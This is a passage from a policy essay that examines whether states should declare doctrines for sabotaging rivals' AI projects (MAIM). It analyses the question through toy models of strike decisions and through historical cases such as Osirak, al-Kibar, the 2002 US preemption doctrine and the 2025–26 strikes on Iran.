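Hurd adds that the label can help to legitimise a war even when nobody agrees on what it covers. *If I Had a Rocket Launcher*, an article in the Houston Law Review, makes a similar argument about the American military. It argues that as the limits on self-defence eroded, the law became a foundation for a "forever war", and rules that lawyers once thought would radically restrict the use of force came to expand it.

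It is less clear that the exception causes wars. Governments take trouble to present their wars as lawful, which is good evidence that they value the justification, but it doesn't show that they fight wars they would otherwise have avoided. Hurd accepts this. He writes that the change in legal justification is not evidence of how often states use force, but also that it makes the choice to use force easier. Both statements can be true only if something else offsets this effect, or if the justification matters mainly after leaders have decided to use force.

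He also grants that the law constrains governments. A government finds it harder to act when it has no ready legal reason, and other states can reject the reason it gives, as when much of the world condemned the 2003 invasion of Iraq as illegal. This probably protects AI projects today. Training a model is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading, so a government that bombed a data centre tomorrow would struggle to justify it legally. A declared doctrine would be an attempt to supply that justification, and if other states came to accept it, the protection would weaken.

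### Self-defence or coercion

MAIM's defenders and their critics at RAND disagree partly about who may claim self-defence. In the commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) accuse MAIM of coercion. Hendrycks and Khoja reject the charge because it "mistakes self-defense for aggression".

The reply defends the motive for an attack. RAND's other objections concern what would happen if states adopted the policy, and a good motive doesn't answer those. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay, lists them:

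- Neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible.
- Intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war.
- A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike, so the threat rewards speed.
- Two states watching each other for ambiguous signs of danger, each ready to attack, would live in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

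The first and last of these are in tension, because leaders who know that they can't destroy a rival's AI programme have little reason to stay ready to attack. Both can hold if a frightened government might try an attack that better-informed officials would expect to fail. The figure of hundreds of targets also applies to disabling a whole AI sector, and an attacker that wanted to delay one training run would need to damage far fewer sites.

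A doctrine that justifies sabotage as self-defence could help both sides justify attacks. Suppose that Washington and Beijing both adopted it. Each would regard the other's leading project as a bid for dominance and its own as research. If China sabotaged an American laboratory and claimed self-defence, the United States would see an unprovoked attack and could claim self-defence for its response. An escalation ladder would give both sides milder options, but it wouldn't settle which of them was the aggressor.

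Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and that Washington make the promise official doctrine. This is nearly the reverse of a sabotage doctrine. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone, so his proposal depends mainly on resilience, meaning dispersed, hidden and well-defended AI systems and a society that can keep working through disruption.

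His case depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment when one state could dominate the rest. If he is right, no state faces the last chance to act that the self-defence argument requires. He concedes that beliefs matter as much as facts here, and that a single sharp threshold could revive the temptation to attack.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, compares four futures. In one, called Threat of Sabotage, countries slow AI development by threatening one another's projects. Barnett and Scher judge that this future carries a high risk of war and a medium risk of losing control of AI, while continuing today's light regulation carries a medium risk of war and a high risk of losing control. They prefer a negotiated halt to either.

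### Ten alarms

An example with invented numbers makes the trade-off between attacks and dangerous projects easier to see. Let *p* be the chance that a rival's project is truly dangerous, and suppose that stopping a dangerous project is worth 100 to the state that fears it. An attack costs that state 30 militarily, plus a political cost *K*. The state attacks when

*p* × 100 > 30 + *K*.

Over several years, its intelligence agencies raise ten alarms, with *p* of 0.95, 0.8, 0.75, 0.6, 0.55, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Most of them are doubtful, which seems realistic because a rival's progress is hard to observe. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) discusses this difficulty.

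With no doctrine, *K* is 40 and the state attacks only when *p* is above 0.7, so it strikes three projects. The chances that they were harmless are 0.05, 0.2 and 0.25, so the expected number of mistaken strikes is 0.5. The table compares this with three kinds of announcement.

| Announcement | Political cost *K* | Strikes | Expected mistaken strikes | Expected dangerous projects left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
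| None | 40 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.65 |
| Vague trigger that fits every alarm | 15 | 6 | 1.85 | 1.0 |
| Precise trigger that only the two strongest alarms meet | 15 for those two, 60 for the rest | 2 | 0.25 | 3.4 |
| Pledge never to strike first | 60 | 1 | 0.05 | 4.2 |

The vague trigger doubles the number of strikes from three to six and nearly quadruples the mistakes. All three extra strikes hit projects that are at best slightly more likely than not to be dangerous. Under the precise trigger, a strike in response to any of the other eight alarms would break the state's own published limits, so its political cost rises to 60 and the third strike no longer looks worthwhile.

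A vague doctrine might also frighten the rival into fewer alarming projects. If it prevented strong and weak alarms in equal proportion, it would have to prevent half of them to bring the number of strikes back to three. The state should still expect about 0.9 mistakes rather than 0.5, since some of its strikes would be on weak evidence. To get back to 0.5 mistakes, the doctrine would have to prevent nearly three-quarters of the alarms. A vague trigger is poorly suited to this because, given the payoffs described earlier, a rival that doesn't know which work is safe has little reason to hold back.

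An advocate of sabotage would point to the last column, where the vague trigger leaves one dangerous project untouched, compared with 2.65 under no doctrine. Its three extra strikes would, on average, stop 1.65 dangerous projects and hit 1.35 harmless ones. Someone who believes that a single dangerous project could kill everyone might think this worthwhile. That judgement assumes that every strike succeeds and that the cost of retaliation stays at 30. Both assumptions favour the attacker.

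The precise trigger reduces mistaken strikes only if officials apply it as written. If they stretched it to cover the third alarm, the state would strike three times, with 0.5 expected mistakes, the same as with no doctrine. If they stretched it to cover the fourth as well, the state would strike four times, with 0.9 expected mistakes, more than if it had announced nothing.

The result also depends on how much the announcement changes *K*, and the fall from 40 to 15 is invented. A doctrine might even raise the political cost of a strike. Opponents at home and abroad would have years to organise against it, and some would call it an unlawful threat as soon as the government published it. Public opinion surveys can help estimate the size and direction of the change, but they can't measure what allied governments would do.

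An attacker that doesn't care about political cost has a *K* of zero with or without a doctrine, so it strikes in response to the same seven alarms either way. An announcement can't make attacks any easier for such a state. If it deters the rival from even one of the projects behind those alarms, there are fewer strikes.

Military cost can matter more than either wording. If the target could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and this raised the military cost from 30 to 80, even the vague doctrine would produce no strikes, because 80 plus 15 equals the value of stopping the most likely threat. Between the United States and China, fear of retaliation might therefore outweigh any legal argument. The licensing effect would be largest against countries that can't retaliate, even if the government had written its doctrine with China in mind.

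A target can also raise the attacker's costs by protecting itself. Defences that raised the military cost from 30 to 55 would exactly cancel the reduction in the attacker's costs that the vague doctrine provides. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly propose deterring AI-related conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, warn that heavy defences can look like escalation. In this example, though, a state that held back from protecting its data centres to reassure its rivals would be less costly to attack.

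### The commitment trap

A leader may also strike because inaction would look weak. The political scientist Scott Sagan described this problem in "The Commitment Trap" (2000), an *International Security* article about American hints that a chemical or biological attack might bring a nuclear reply. He argued that such threats deter partly because they bind the person who makes them. If an enemy used chemical weapons anyway, a president who had made such a threat would feel compelled to act on it to protect his reputation. A government therefore has to weigh the extra deterrence against the greater chance of a nuclear response if deterrence fails.

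In the example, this is a penalty for doing nothing. Suppose a rival's laboratory openly starts a research programme that meets the precise trigger, but the attacker's own agencies privately put the chance of real danger at only 0.3. The political cost of striking is 15, so an attack would be worth 30 − 45, or −15, and a leader free to choose would not attack. If the penalty for backing down in public is 20, the leader does better to attack and lose 15 than to back down and lose 20, though the state gains nothing from the attack.

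Fearon found that tying one's hands makes threats more credible but raises the risk of war. The commitment trap is that risk seen from the attacker's side, where a leader who has made a threat feels pressure to carry it out. The pressure is strong when everyone can see that the rival has crossed the line. A vague trigger weakens it, because a leader who never said exactly what would prompt an attack can plausibly say that nothing has. But vague wording also does the most to license strikes on doubtful evidence. The most likely compromise is a precise condition with an optional response, so that the state breaks its word if it attacks when the condition is not met, but not if it holds back when the condition is met. A claim of self-defence leaves the response optional in the same way.

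A leader who has to respond, and needs to be seen doing so, will tend to choose open steps on the escalation ladder over milder ones such as covert sabotage. Sabotage that nobody can trace doesn't show voters or rivals that the leader kept a promise. Open steps do, but they cause more damage and carry a greater risk of retaliation.

Leaders don't always carry out the threats they announce. In August 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. After a sarin attack near Damascus a year later, he prepared air strikes, asked Congress to approve them, and then accepted a deal under which Syria agreed to give up its chemical stockpile. His earlier statement had pushed him towards an attack he was reluctant to make, and critics accused him of damaging American credibility when he didn't carry it out. He could call off the strikes because the deal gave him a concession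 to point to. A leader who had threatened a rival's AI project would want a similar way out, such as the rival agreeing to admit inspectors.

### When other states borrow the claim

On Hurd's account, governments defend their attacks by citing what other states have done, which may be how a claim spreads. Hurd cites a 2014 article by Kerstin Fisk and Jennifer Ramos that describes preventive self-defence as a "cascading norm". The next section examines how far governments copied earlier doctrines.

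The example of the ten alarms also shows how copying could harm the state that started it. Suppose the United States publishes a vague doctrine that halves the alarms about China, and it strikes three times, as it would have without a doctrine. Another state then adopts the same argument and faces ten similar alarms about American laboratories, none of which has changed its plans. That state used to strike three times and now strikes six. Total strikes rise from six to nine, and all three extra strikes land in the United States.

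This result would require an attacker willing to risk American retaliation, so states might use the copied claim more often in regional rivalries where neither side has nuclear weapons. The countries harmed would then have had no part in writing the doctrine.

Copying might also benefit strong states more than weak ones. Hurd argues that the law tends to move towards what the strongest states want, so other governments might reject an American argument when a weaker state borrowed it. But the United States would be badly placed to lead the protest, because its diplomats would have to explain why other states could not use the same reasoning. Allies that had accepted the original doctrine would have to explain this too.

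If the American doctrine named intelligence recursion as a trigger for sabotage, it would cover the declared plans of Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both American companies. A foreign government could then quote the doctrine word for word to justify sabotaging either company.

### Sabotage that needs no public reason

All of this assumes that the attacker has to justify itself. A state that sabotages a training run and denies it avoids the political consequences unless someone exposes it, and it can ignore its own published limits at little risk.

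To add covert sabotage to the example, suppose it achieves half as much as an open strike, so stopping a dangerous project this way is worth 50. Carrying it out subtracts 10. The sabotage has a one-in-four chance of being exposed, in which case the attacker suffers the same political damage as from an open strike. For each alarm, the state chooses whichever option is worth most to it, including doing nothing.

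| Announcement | Open strikes | Covert sabotage | Total attacks | Expected mistaken attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.85 |
| Vague trigger | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3.15 |
| Precise trigger | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1.35 |

The precise trigger still does better than the vague one, but it restrains attacks much less than before. It cuts them from six to five instead of from three to two, and three of the five fall outside the state's declared limits. If the attacker were certain of never being caught, there would be eight attacks under all three policies.

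In the table, the state does all its sabotage in secret when it has no doctrine. Under either doctrine, it attacks the most threatening projects openly, because it now has an acceptable reason and an open strike does more damage. Other governments can judge an open attack against the announced conditions, and the target knows whom to negotiate with. But the target's government also comes under more pressure to retaliate, and missiles kill people, unlike a corrupted training run.

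## Two earlier doctrines: Israel after 1981 and the United States after 2002

Two governments have announced something close to a sabotage doctrine, though against nuclear weapons rather than AI. In 1981 Israel declared that it would not let an enemy build weapons of mass destruction. In 2002 the United States declared that it would strike some threats before they were imminent in the usual sense. Both gave a legal reason, and both later had occasions to follow or ignore their doctrine.

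### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that French and Italian engineers were building near Baghdad. The next day Israel's government said that Iraq meant to make atomic bombs with the reactor and use them against Israel. Its statement, which UN ambassador Yehuda Blum sent to the Security Council as the *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981), ended with a pledge that the government would under no circumstances "allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against our people". The pledge became known as the Begin doctrine, after the prime minister, Menachem Begin. A few days later, The Jerusalem Post recounts, Begin told CBS that the raid would be "a precedent for every future government in Israel".

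Israel's pledge came a day after it bombed Osirak, too late to warn Iraq, but Iraq had already foreseen an attack. Its foreign minister, Saadoun Hammadi, reminded the UN Security Council that Iraq had written to it in July 1980 predicting an air strike on the reactor. Blum told the same meeting that Israel had repeatedly demanded, in public and through diplomats, an end to foreign help for Iraq's programme. Israel had not, however, published what it would do, or when, if the demand failed.

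That omission may have mattered. Two days after the raid, the U.S. Embassy in Tel Aviv (1981) reported in a cable that American talks with Begin about the reactor had lapsed after December, around the change of administration in Washington, and that neither side had pressed to resume them. The embassy thought the lapse might have contributed to his decision to attack. A published deadline would have made it harder for the Reagan administration to let the subject drop.

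Israel's explanation did contain a kind of trigger, the reactor's start-up, which Israeli intelligence expected at the beginning of either July or September 1981. Bombing the reactor once it was running, or "hot", would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad, and the government said no Israeli cabinet could contemplate that. Blum added that Israel had spared two smaller Iraqi reactors because they were already operating. But he also said Iraq would not be able to make a bomb until the mid-1980s. Israel's best opportunity to attack would therefore end within weeks, years before any Iraqi nuclear attack could come. Advocates of sabotaging AI projects likewise argue for acting before the last chance passes.

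Blum based his legal case on the "inherent right of self-defence" in Article 51. He quoted a 1952 lecture by Humphrey Waldock, who had since become president of the International Court of Justice, on the absurdity of making a state wait for "the first and perhaps fatal blow". But Waldock was writing about an "assailant", which suggests a state that has already set out to attack. Stronger support came from two American scholars, Morton Kaplan and Nicholas Katzenbach, who had asked whether a state must allow another the advantages of a military build-up. None of the passages Blum read out dealt with a reactor under international inspection. Time's *Attack*, a report from that month, drew a contrast with 1967, when the Security Council did not condemn Israel for striking first against Egypt. The evidence of an approaching attack was much stronger then.

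Iraq also belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and it accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to the agency's head, Sigvard Eklund, inspectors had accounted for all of Iraq's nuclear material in January 1981. As far as anyone could show, Iraq had kept to the one limit that other governments had agreed on, and Israel bombed its reactor anyway. Eklund concluded that Israel had attacked the inspection system as well as the reactor. The Begin doctrine contained a threat but no assurance, and any state that studied it would have learned that admitting inspectors did not make it safe.

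Israel had some reason for its distrust. By Blum's account, Iraq had insisted on weapons-grade fuel when its supplier offered a much lower grade. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had done secret work at the site they had been visiting.

### What the raid cost Israel

On 19 June the Security Council adopted *Resolution 487* (1981) by fifteen votes to none. It strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter, held that Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to refrain in future from "any such acts or threats thereof". The reference to threats extends the call to the doctrine as well as the raid. Hammadi had told the Council that Begin vowed at a press conference on 10 June to do all he could to destroy the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it.

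Ireland's ambassador, Noel Dorr, gave the most careful answer to Israel's claim of self-defence, in the UN Security Council's *2283rd Meeting* (1981). He thought the claim rested on a series of guesses: that Iraq would secretly develop a bomb within three to five years, that it would then use it, and that only an immediate strike could remove the danger. If the Council accepted this as self-defence, he said, the right would become "virtually unlimited", with each state the judge of its own fears. He then asked whether Iraq would be free to strike Israel, which many people believed already had the bomb. One head of government had argued, though only in words, that it would be, about a week after Israel's attack, and Dorr found the logic hard to refute.

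Israel faced milder consequences than its critics had predicted. Shimon Peres, then leader of the opposition, had warned that after a raid Israel would be like a "thistle in the wilderness", according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Opera*, while Yitzhak Shamir thought that opponents greatly exaggerated the likely backlash. In *Israel's Air Strike on Iraq's Nuclear Facility* (Tanter, 1981), Raymond Tanter, a White House aide, recommended a "middle course" that would distance Washington somewhat from the strike without punishing Israel severely. The administration more or less followed this advice. It held back six F-16 fighters, voted for the resolution, and told the Israeli ambassador that it would veto any sanctions, according to the Egyptian news site Al Manassa. It released the aircraft that August. The IAEA suspended technical assistance to Israel, and the General Assembly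 also condemned the raid in November, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981*.

Begin still resented it. In December he told the American ambassador that Washington had "punished" Israel three times in six months (*Text of Begin's Statement*, JTA, 1981). An American intelligence assessment from July 1981, quoted in the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak*, concluded that the raid had also hurt American interests and might divide Washington from its moderate Arab partners. A state that strikes under its own doctrine can harm its allies' interests, which gives them a reason to care what the doctrine contains.

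It is hard to say whether the legal claim reduced the consequences for Israel at all. It won no votes on the Council. Margaret Thatcher rejected it in a private letter from 10 Downing Street (1981), partly because Iraq had not engaged in active hostilities with Israel for some years. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, explained her vote on the narrower ground that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, without saying that a state must always wait for an attack. Dorr mentioned a suspicion that some governments were deploring in public what they condoned in private. If the suspicion was right, those governments would have been relieved that the reactor was gone even without Blum's quotations.

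### What Iraq did next

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer drew on Iraqi sources and concluded that the raid set off a nuclear weapons programme where none had really existed. Before the raid, she argues, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb without ever deciding to, and Osirak was badly suited to producing plutonium for weapons. Afterwards Saddam Hussein put money and people into enriching uranium in secret, a slower and harder route that still brought Iraq close to a bomb within a decade. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) reports similar evidence from American documents released forty years after the raid, which it says strongly suggest that the Europeans building the reactor had already quietly contained Iraq's ambitions.

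Defenders of the raid reply that the time it gained proved valuable. Israel National News reports that Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, sent the man who had commanded Israel's air force in 1981 a photograph of the ruined reactor, with a note thanking him for making "our job easier in Desert Storm". Saddam's interest in the bomb predated the raid. Blum cited a 1975 interview in which Saddam described his purchases of nuclear technology as the first Arab attempt at nuclear armament. Hal Brands and David Palkki drew on captured Iraqi records in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011) and found that he hoped a bomb would let Iraq fight a conventional war against Israel.

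These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Saddam could have wanted a bomb all along and funded a serious attempt only after 1981. The accounts mainly disagree about how soon Osirak would have given him one with French technicians on site and inspectors visiting, which nobody can now observe. I lean towards Braut-Hegghammer's view of how the raid affected the programme's size, and much less firmly towards her view of whether Israel would have been safer without the raid.

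The threat itself did little for Israel. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but Begin's vow may have had little to do with that, since Iraq's talks with France about a replacement came to nothing. The broader pledge failed. Iraq worked on a bomb through most of the 1980s, which the doctrine forbade, and Israel did not strike again, apparently because it did not know the extent of the programme. American planners in 1991 knew of only a fraction of the sites that inspectors later found. A scattered enrichment effort is harder to see than a reactor, and an AI developer that feared an attack on its largest data centre would have a similar reason to spread its work around.

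### Syria, 2007: a strike with no claim

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert. In April 2008 American officials said it had been a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that it was very likely a reactor. Ehud Olmert's government announced nothing, claimed no legal right and sent no report to the Security Council under Article 51. Israel formally acknowledged the attack only in March 2018. Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace, denied that it had been building a reactor, and cleared the site. The Council passed no resolution, and few governments protested.

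Israel attacked the same kind of target in 1981 and 2007. It publicly justified the 1981 attack on Osirak and drew unanimous condemnation, but kept quiet about the 2007 attack on al-Kibar and drew almost no response. This suggests that a public legal claim increases the backlash against an attack, though the two cases also differed in other ways. Osirak was a declared reactor with European builders and regular inspections, and the raid killed a French technician. Al-Kibar was secret, and Syria could hardly demand sympathy without admitting what had stood there. Israeli officials reportedly also reckoned that Syria's president would feel less pressure to retaliate if he wasn't publicly humiliated.

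If that calculation was right, it weakens one hope for declared doctrines. An attacker that publicly justifies itself lets other governments judge the attack against its stated conditions, but also makes it harder for the victim to avoid responding.

The Begin doctrine had been on record for two decades when Syria started building its reactor, and Syria, unlike Iraq, hid the project. It is less clear whether the doctrine pushed Olmert to strike. Begin had said that every later prime minister would act as he had. Benjamin Netanyahu's government presented the policy as unbroken when it acknowledged the raid in 2018, and Israeli leaders did so again over their strikes on Iran in 2025. But Olmert, like Begin, faced a hostile neighbour with a reactor close to start-up, and he might have struck without the doctrine.

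### The American doctrine of 2002

President George W. Bush set out his version at the West Point military academy on 1 June 2002, nine months after the attacks of 11 September. "If we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long," he said (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Bush and Preventive War*). His administration published the legal reasoning that September in a chapter of the National Security Strategy called *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends* (White House).

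The White House started from the older right to strike first against an imminent attack. Lawyers had usually looked for a visible sign that an attack was coming, such as armies mobilising. The White House argued that terrorists and "rogue states" would give no such sign, because they could hide their weapons and use them without warning, so the government had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to these enemies. It held that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting early, even if the time and place of the attack were uncertain.

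Israel had at least named a reactor and two dates. The White House's strategy allowed action against a "sufficient threat" and left the American government to decide what was sufficient. *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* (O'Hanlon and Rice, 2002) points out that the strategy kept the respectable word "preemption" but stretched it to cover preventive war.

The 2002 National Security Strategy did include some limits. It promised better intelligence, close consultation with allies, and "measured" force aimed at eliminating a specific threat. The Bush administration had evidently considered that other countries might imitate the doctrine. The strategy warned them not to use preemption "as a pretext for aggression", but it gave no test for telling a pretext from a genuine case.

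Supporters of the American doctrine expected its announcement to restrain other countries. The Heritage Foundation's *The New National Security Strategy* argued that a credible threat to strike might deter a country from pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Critics called the doctrine destabilising from the start. *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy* points out that only the formal announcement was new, since American governments had used preventive force, and argued about it, long before.

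### The war that did not use it

The United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq in law mainly by citing Security Council resolutions, although most people remember the invasion as the doctrine put into practice. In its letter of 20 March 2003 reporting the invasion to the Council, it relied on three resolutions. Resolution 678 of 1990 had authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, Resolution 687 of 1991 had made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire, and Resolution 1441 of November 2002 had found Iraq in "material breach". The United States argued that this breach revived the 1990 authorisation. It mentioned defending itself only briefly. Britain and Australia made the same kind of argument to the Council.

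Britain, the most important American ally, could not have joined the invasion on the ground of pre-emption. Its attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had advised Tony Blair on 7 March 2003 that international law allowed a proportionate response to an imminent attack but recognised no broader right to pre-empt danger.

The 2002 doctrine didn't supply the legal reason for attacking Iraq, which weakens the claim that doctrines license wars. But the Bush administration could rely on twelve years of Security Council resolutions about Iraq. No such resolutions exist about any AI laboratory, and the veto makes them unlikely where the United States or China is the target, so the legal argument for sabotage would have to rest on the doctrine alone.

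The doctrine may still have helped build political support for the war. The White House published it in September 2002, and Congress voted to authorise force against Iraq in October. But war planning had started in late 2001, so the wish to attack came before the doctrine, and the 11 September attacks had produced both.

After the invasion, American inspectors concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and held no stockpiles of banned weapons. The strategy had promised "timely, accurate information on threats", but promising good intelligence in a published doctrine does not ensure that the intelligence is good.

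That failure seems to have restrained Bush in 2007, when Olmert asked him to bomb al-Kibar. Bush wrote in his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), that American agencies were confident the building was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, and that he could not justify attacking a sovereign state on that basis. He declined, although his own doctrine, which tolerated uncertainty, was still official policy. Israel then attacked the site without American participation.

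Other adversaries reacted in different ways. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in December 2003, and Bush's supporters credited fear of American force. But Libya had also been bargaining for years to escape sanctions, and Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts there that October. American intelligence later judged that Iran had stopped work on weapon design in late 2003, mainly because of international pressure. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, said after the fall of Baghdad that the war showed the need for a powerful deterrent, and tested a bomb in 2006. The invasion probably influenced all three governments more than the document did.

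### Who copied the claim

Other governments soon adopted the language of pre-emption. Australia's prime minister, John Howard, said in December 2002 that he would strike terrorists in a neighbouring country if they were about to attack Australia, and several South-East Asian governments protested. In February 2003 a North Korean official said that pre-emptive attack was not an exclusive American right. That April, India's foreign minister, Yashwant Sinha, said India had a better case for acting against Pakistan than the United States had against Iraq. In August 2004 Iran's defence minister, Ali Shamkhani, made much the same point as the North Korean official. A few weeks later, after the Beslan school siege, Russia's chief of staff said that Russia would strike terrorist bases anywhere in the world.

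This is the best available evidence for the fourth claim in the earlier table, that other states copy such doctrines, but it only covers what governments said. India did not attack Pakistan in 2003, and neither North Korea nor Iran struck the United States. Several of these governments used the American text mainly to embarrass Washington. Hurd cites Kerstin Fisk and Jennifer Ramos's phrase "cascading norm", which the evidence supports well if it means that the legal claim spread, but less well if it means that attacks did.

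Russia is the hardest case to judge. When Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine in February 2022, he cited Article 51 and, in the same speech, complained about the American invasion of Iraq. In May he called his own war pre-emptive. He was plainly using the vocabulary of the American doctrine, but twenty years had passed and he gave several other reasons for the war. He would very likely have invaded even if the White House had worded one chapter of its 2002 strategy differently.

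### The answer from the United Nations

Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, told the General Assembly in September 2003 that the new reasoning could set precedents for a spread of unilateral and lawless force. Later that year he set up the High-level Panel. In the United Nations' *Courage to fulfil our responsibilities*, he described its sixteen members as people of many nations and points of view. They included Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to Bush's father, and former foreign ministers of Russia and China.

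The United Nations panel was making a judgement about legality when it wrote in *A more secure world* (2004) that allowing one to act is to allow all. It argued that the world contains too many *perceived* threats for each state to act lawfully on its own perception. Dorr had made the same argument in 1981, with Iraq and Israel as his example. The panel also quoted what Harry Truman told the strong at the UN's founding conference in 1945: "we must deny ourselves the license to do always as we please".

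The sentence was only partly right as a forecast, since many governments claimed the right but few used it. It was more accurate about what governments would accept. At the World Summit in 2005, they declared the Charter's existing rules sufficient, rejecting the wider right that the White House wanted. They also did not adopt the panel's five tests for using force. A state that now announced a doctrine for AI would face many governments that had already considered and rejected the general argument.

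### What became of the American text

The White House updated the strategy in March 2006 and said that the place of preemption in it had not changed. Barack Obama's first strategy, in 2010, dropped the passage on adapting the concept of imminence and said the United States would exhaust other options before war whenever possible.

The broader idea of imminence outlasted the 2002 passage. In 2011 Obama's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, defended a more flexible understanding of imminence against al-Qaeda. A Justice Department paper that leaked in 2013 held that the group's leaders could pose an imminent threat even without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. These arguments concerned individual terrorists, and the lawyers were careful to say so. Still, a licensing effect on the announcing state would look like this, with the government dropping an unpopular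 doctrine and its lawyers keeping the useful part. But drone strikes might have led to the same argument without the 2002 doctrine.

American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, fifteen years after the White House had dropped the passage.

### China's bomb, and what a handful of cases can show

Dorr told the Council that at least three times since 1945 a state must have been strongly tempted to strike a rival that was about to get nuclear weapons, but had resisted. He named none of these cases. One was surely the American decision not to strike China.

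*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, describes how the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme. John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be intolerable, and in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow sound out Nikita Khrushchev about joint action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a Chinese bomb was not a great enough threat to justify high military risks or great political damage, and that an attack might miss undiscovered facilities. On 15 September Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed to oppose an "unprovoked" unilateral attack. China tested its first bomb a month later.

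The United States had no doctrine of this kind in 1964, and it didn't attack. Even with the later cases, there are only a few examples.

| Decision | Doctrine already public? | Legal reason given | Attack? | Security Council's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States on China, 1964 | No | None needed | No | None |
| Israel on Osirak, 1981 | No; announced the day after | Self-defence | Yes | Unanimous condemnation |
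| United States on Iraq, 2003 | Yes, for six months | Council resolutions | Yes | No condemnation; the United States has a veto |
| United States on Syria, 2007 | Yes, for five years | None needed | No | None |
| Israel on Syria, 2007 | Yes, for 26 years | None | Yes | None |

The cases include two attacks and one refusal with a doctrine in place, and one attack and one refusal without one. These counts don't support any conclusion, and a different choice of cases would change them.

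More cases would not fully solve the problem, because frightened governments are more likely both to announce doctrines and to attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten governments in a hundred are badly frightened of a rival's programme. Eight of them announce a doctrine, and half of the ten attack. Of the ninety calmer governments, two announce a doctrine and one in fifty attacks. Even if announcing a doctrine has no effect on the chance of attack in either group, about 40% of the announcing governments would attack, against 3% of the rest. Statistical studies of attacks on nuclear programmes try to correct for this, with limited success.

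Restraint is even harder to count. Attacks are visible and usually debated at the United Nations, but a decision not to attack may be recorded only in a memorandum that stays secret for thirty years. If a rival quietly gave up a project for fear of a doctrine, there may be no record at all. Most of Israel's files on its enemies since 1981 are still closed. If they show that a cabinet dropped a strike because the target had not crossed the line Begin set, they would be the first good evidence that a doctrine restrained the state that declared it.

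The Chinese case gives one hint of how the licensing effect might work. In September 1964, the advisers who rejected an "unprovoked" attack added that if the United States found itself fighting China for other reasons, it should look closely at hitting the nuclear sites. They still worried about the bomb, but they lacked an occasion that would keep the attack from looking like aggression. A published doctrine is meant to provide such an occasion.

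## Strikes on Iran and on Gulf data centres, 2025 to 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the attack nine days later. In 1964 President Johnson's advisers had thought that a war begun for other reasons might give them a chance to attack China's nuclear sites, and Israel's war gave the United States a similar chance in Iran. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran's retaliation included drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, probably the first time a state at war had attacked commercial data centres.

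In September 2025, between the two attacks, Hendrycks and Khoja likened MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Iran had certainly been warned many times, so the comparison depends on whether the warnings changed what Iran did and whether the attackers acted as they had warned.

### The lines announced to Iran

Israel's general line was the Begin doctrine, but Benjamin Netanyahu drew a more exact one at the UN General Assembly in September 2012, when he said that Iran must not complete the stage of enrichment just short of weapons grade. Analysts took this to mean roughly 240 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%. Iran's stock stayed below that level until an interim deal in November 2013, partly because Iran turned some of it into reactor fuel. This is the best evidence from the Iranian case that a precise line can restrain a rival. But Iran also installed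 thousands more centrifuges over the same months, which would have let it cross the line faster later.

Covert sabotage seems to have had the opposite effect. In April 2021 an explosion that Iran blamed on Israel cut power to centrifuges at Natanz, the country's main enrichment site. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60% for the first time. Iran was then negotiating a return to the 2015 nuclear agreement and may have wanted the leverage anyway, but the attack, which falls on the lower part of MAIM's escalation ladder, did not make it more cautious.

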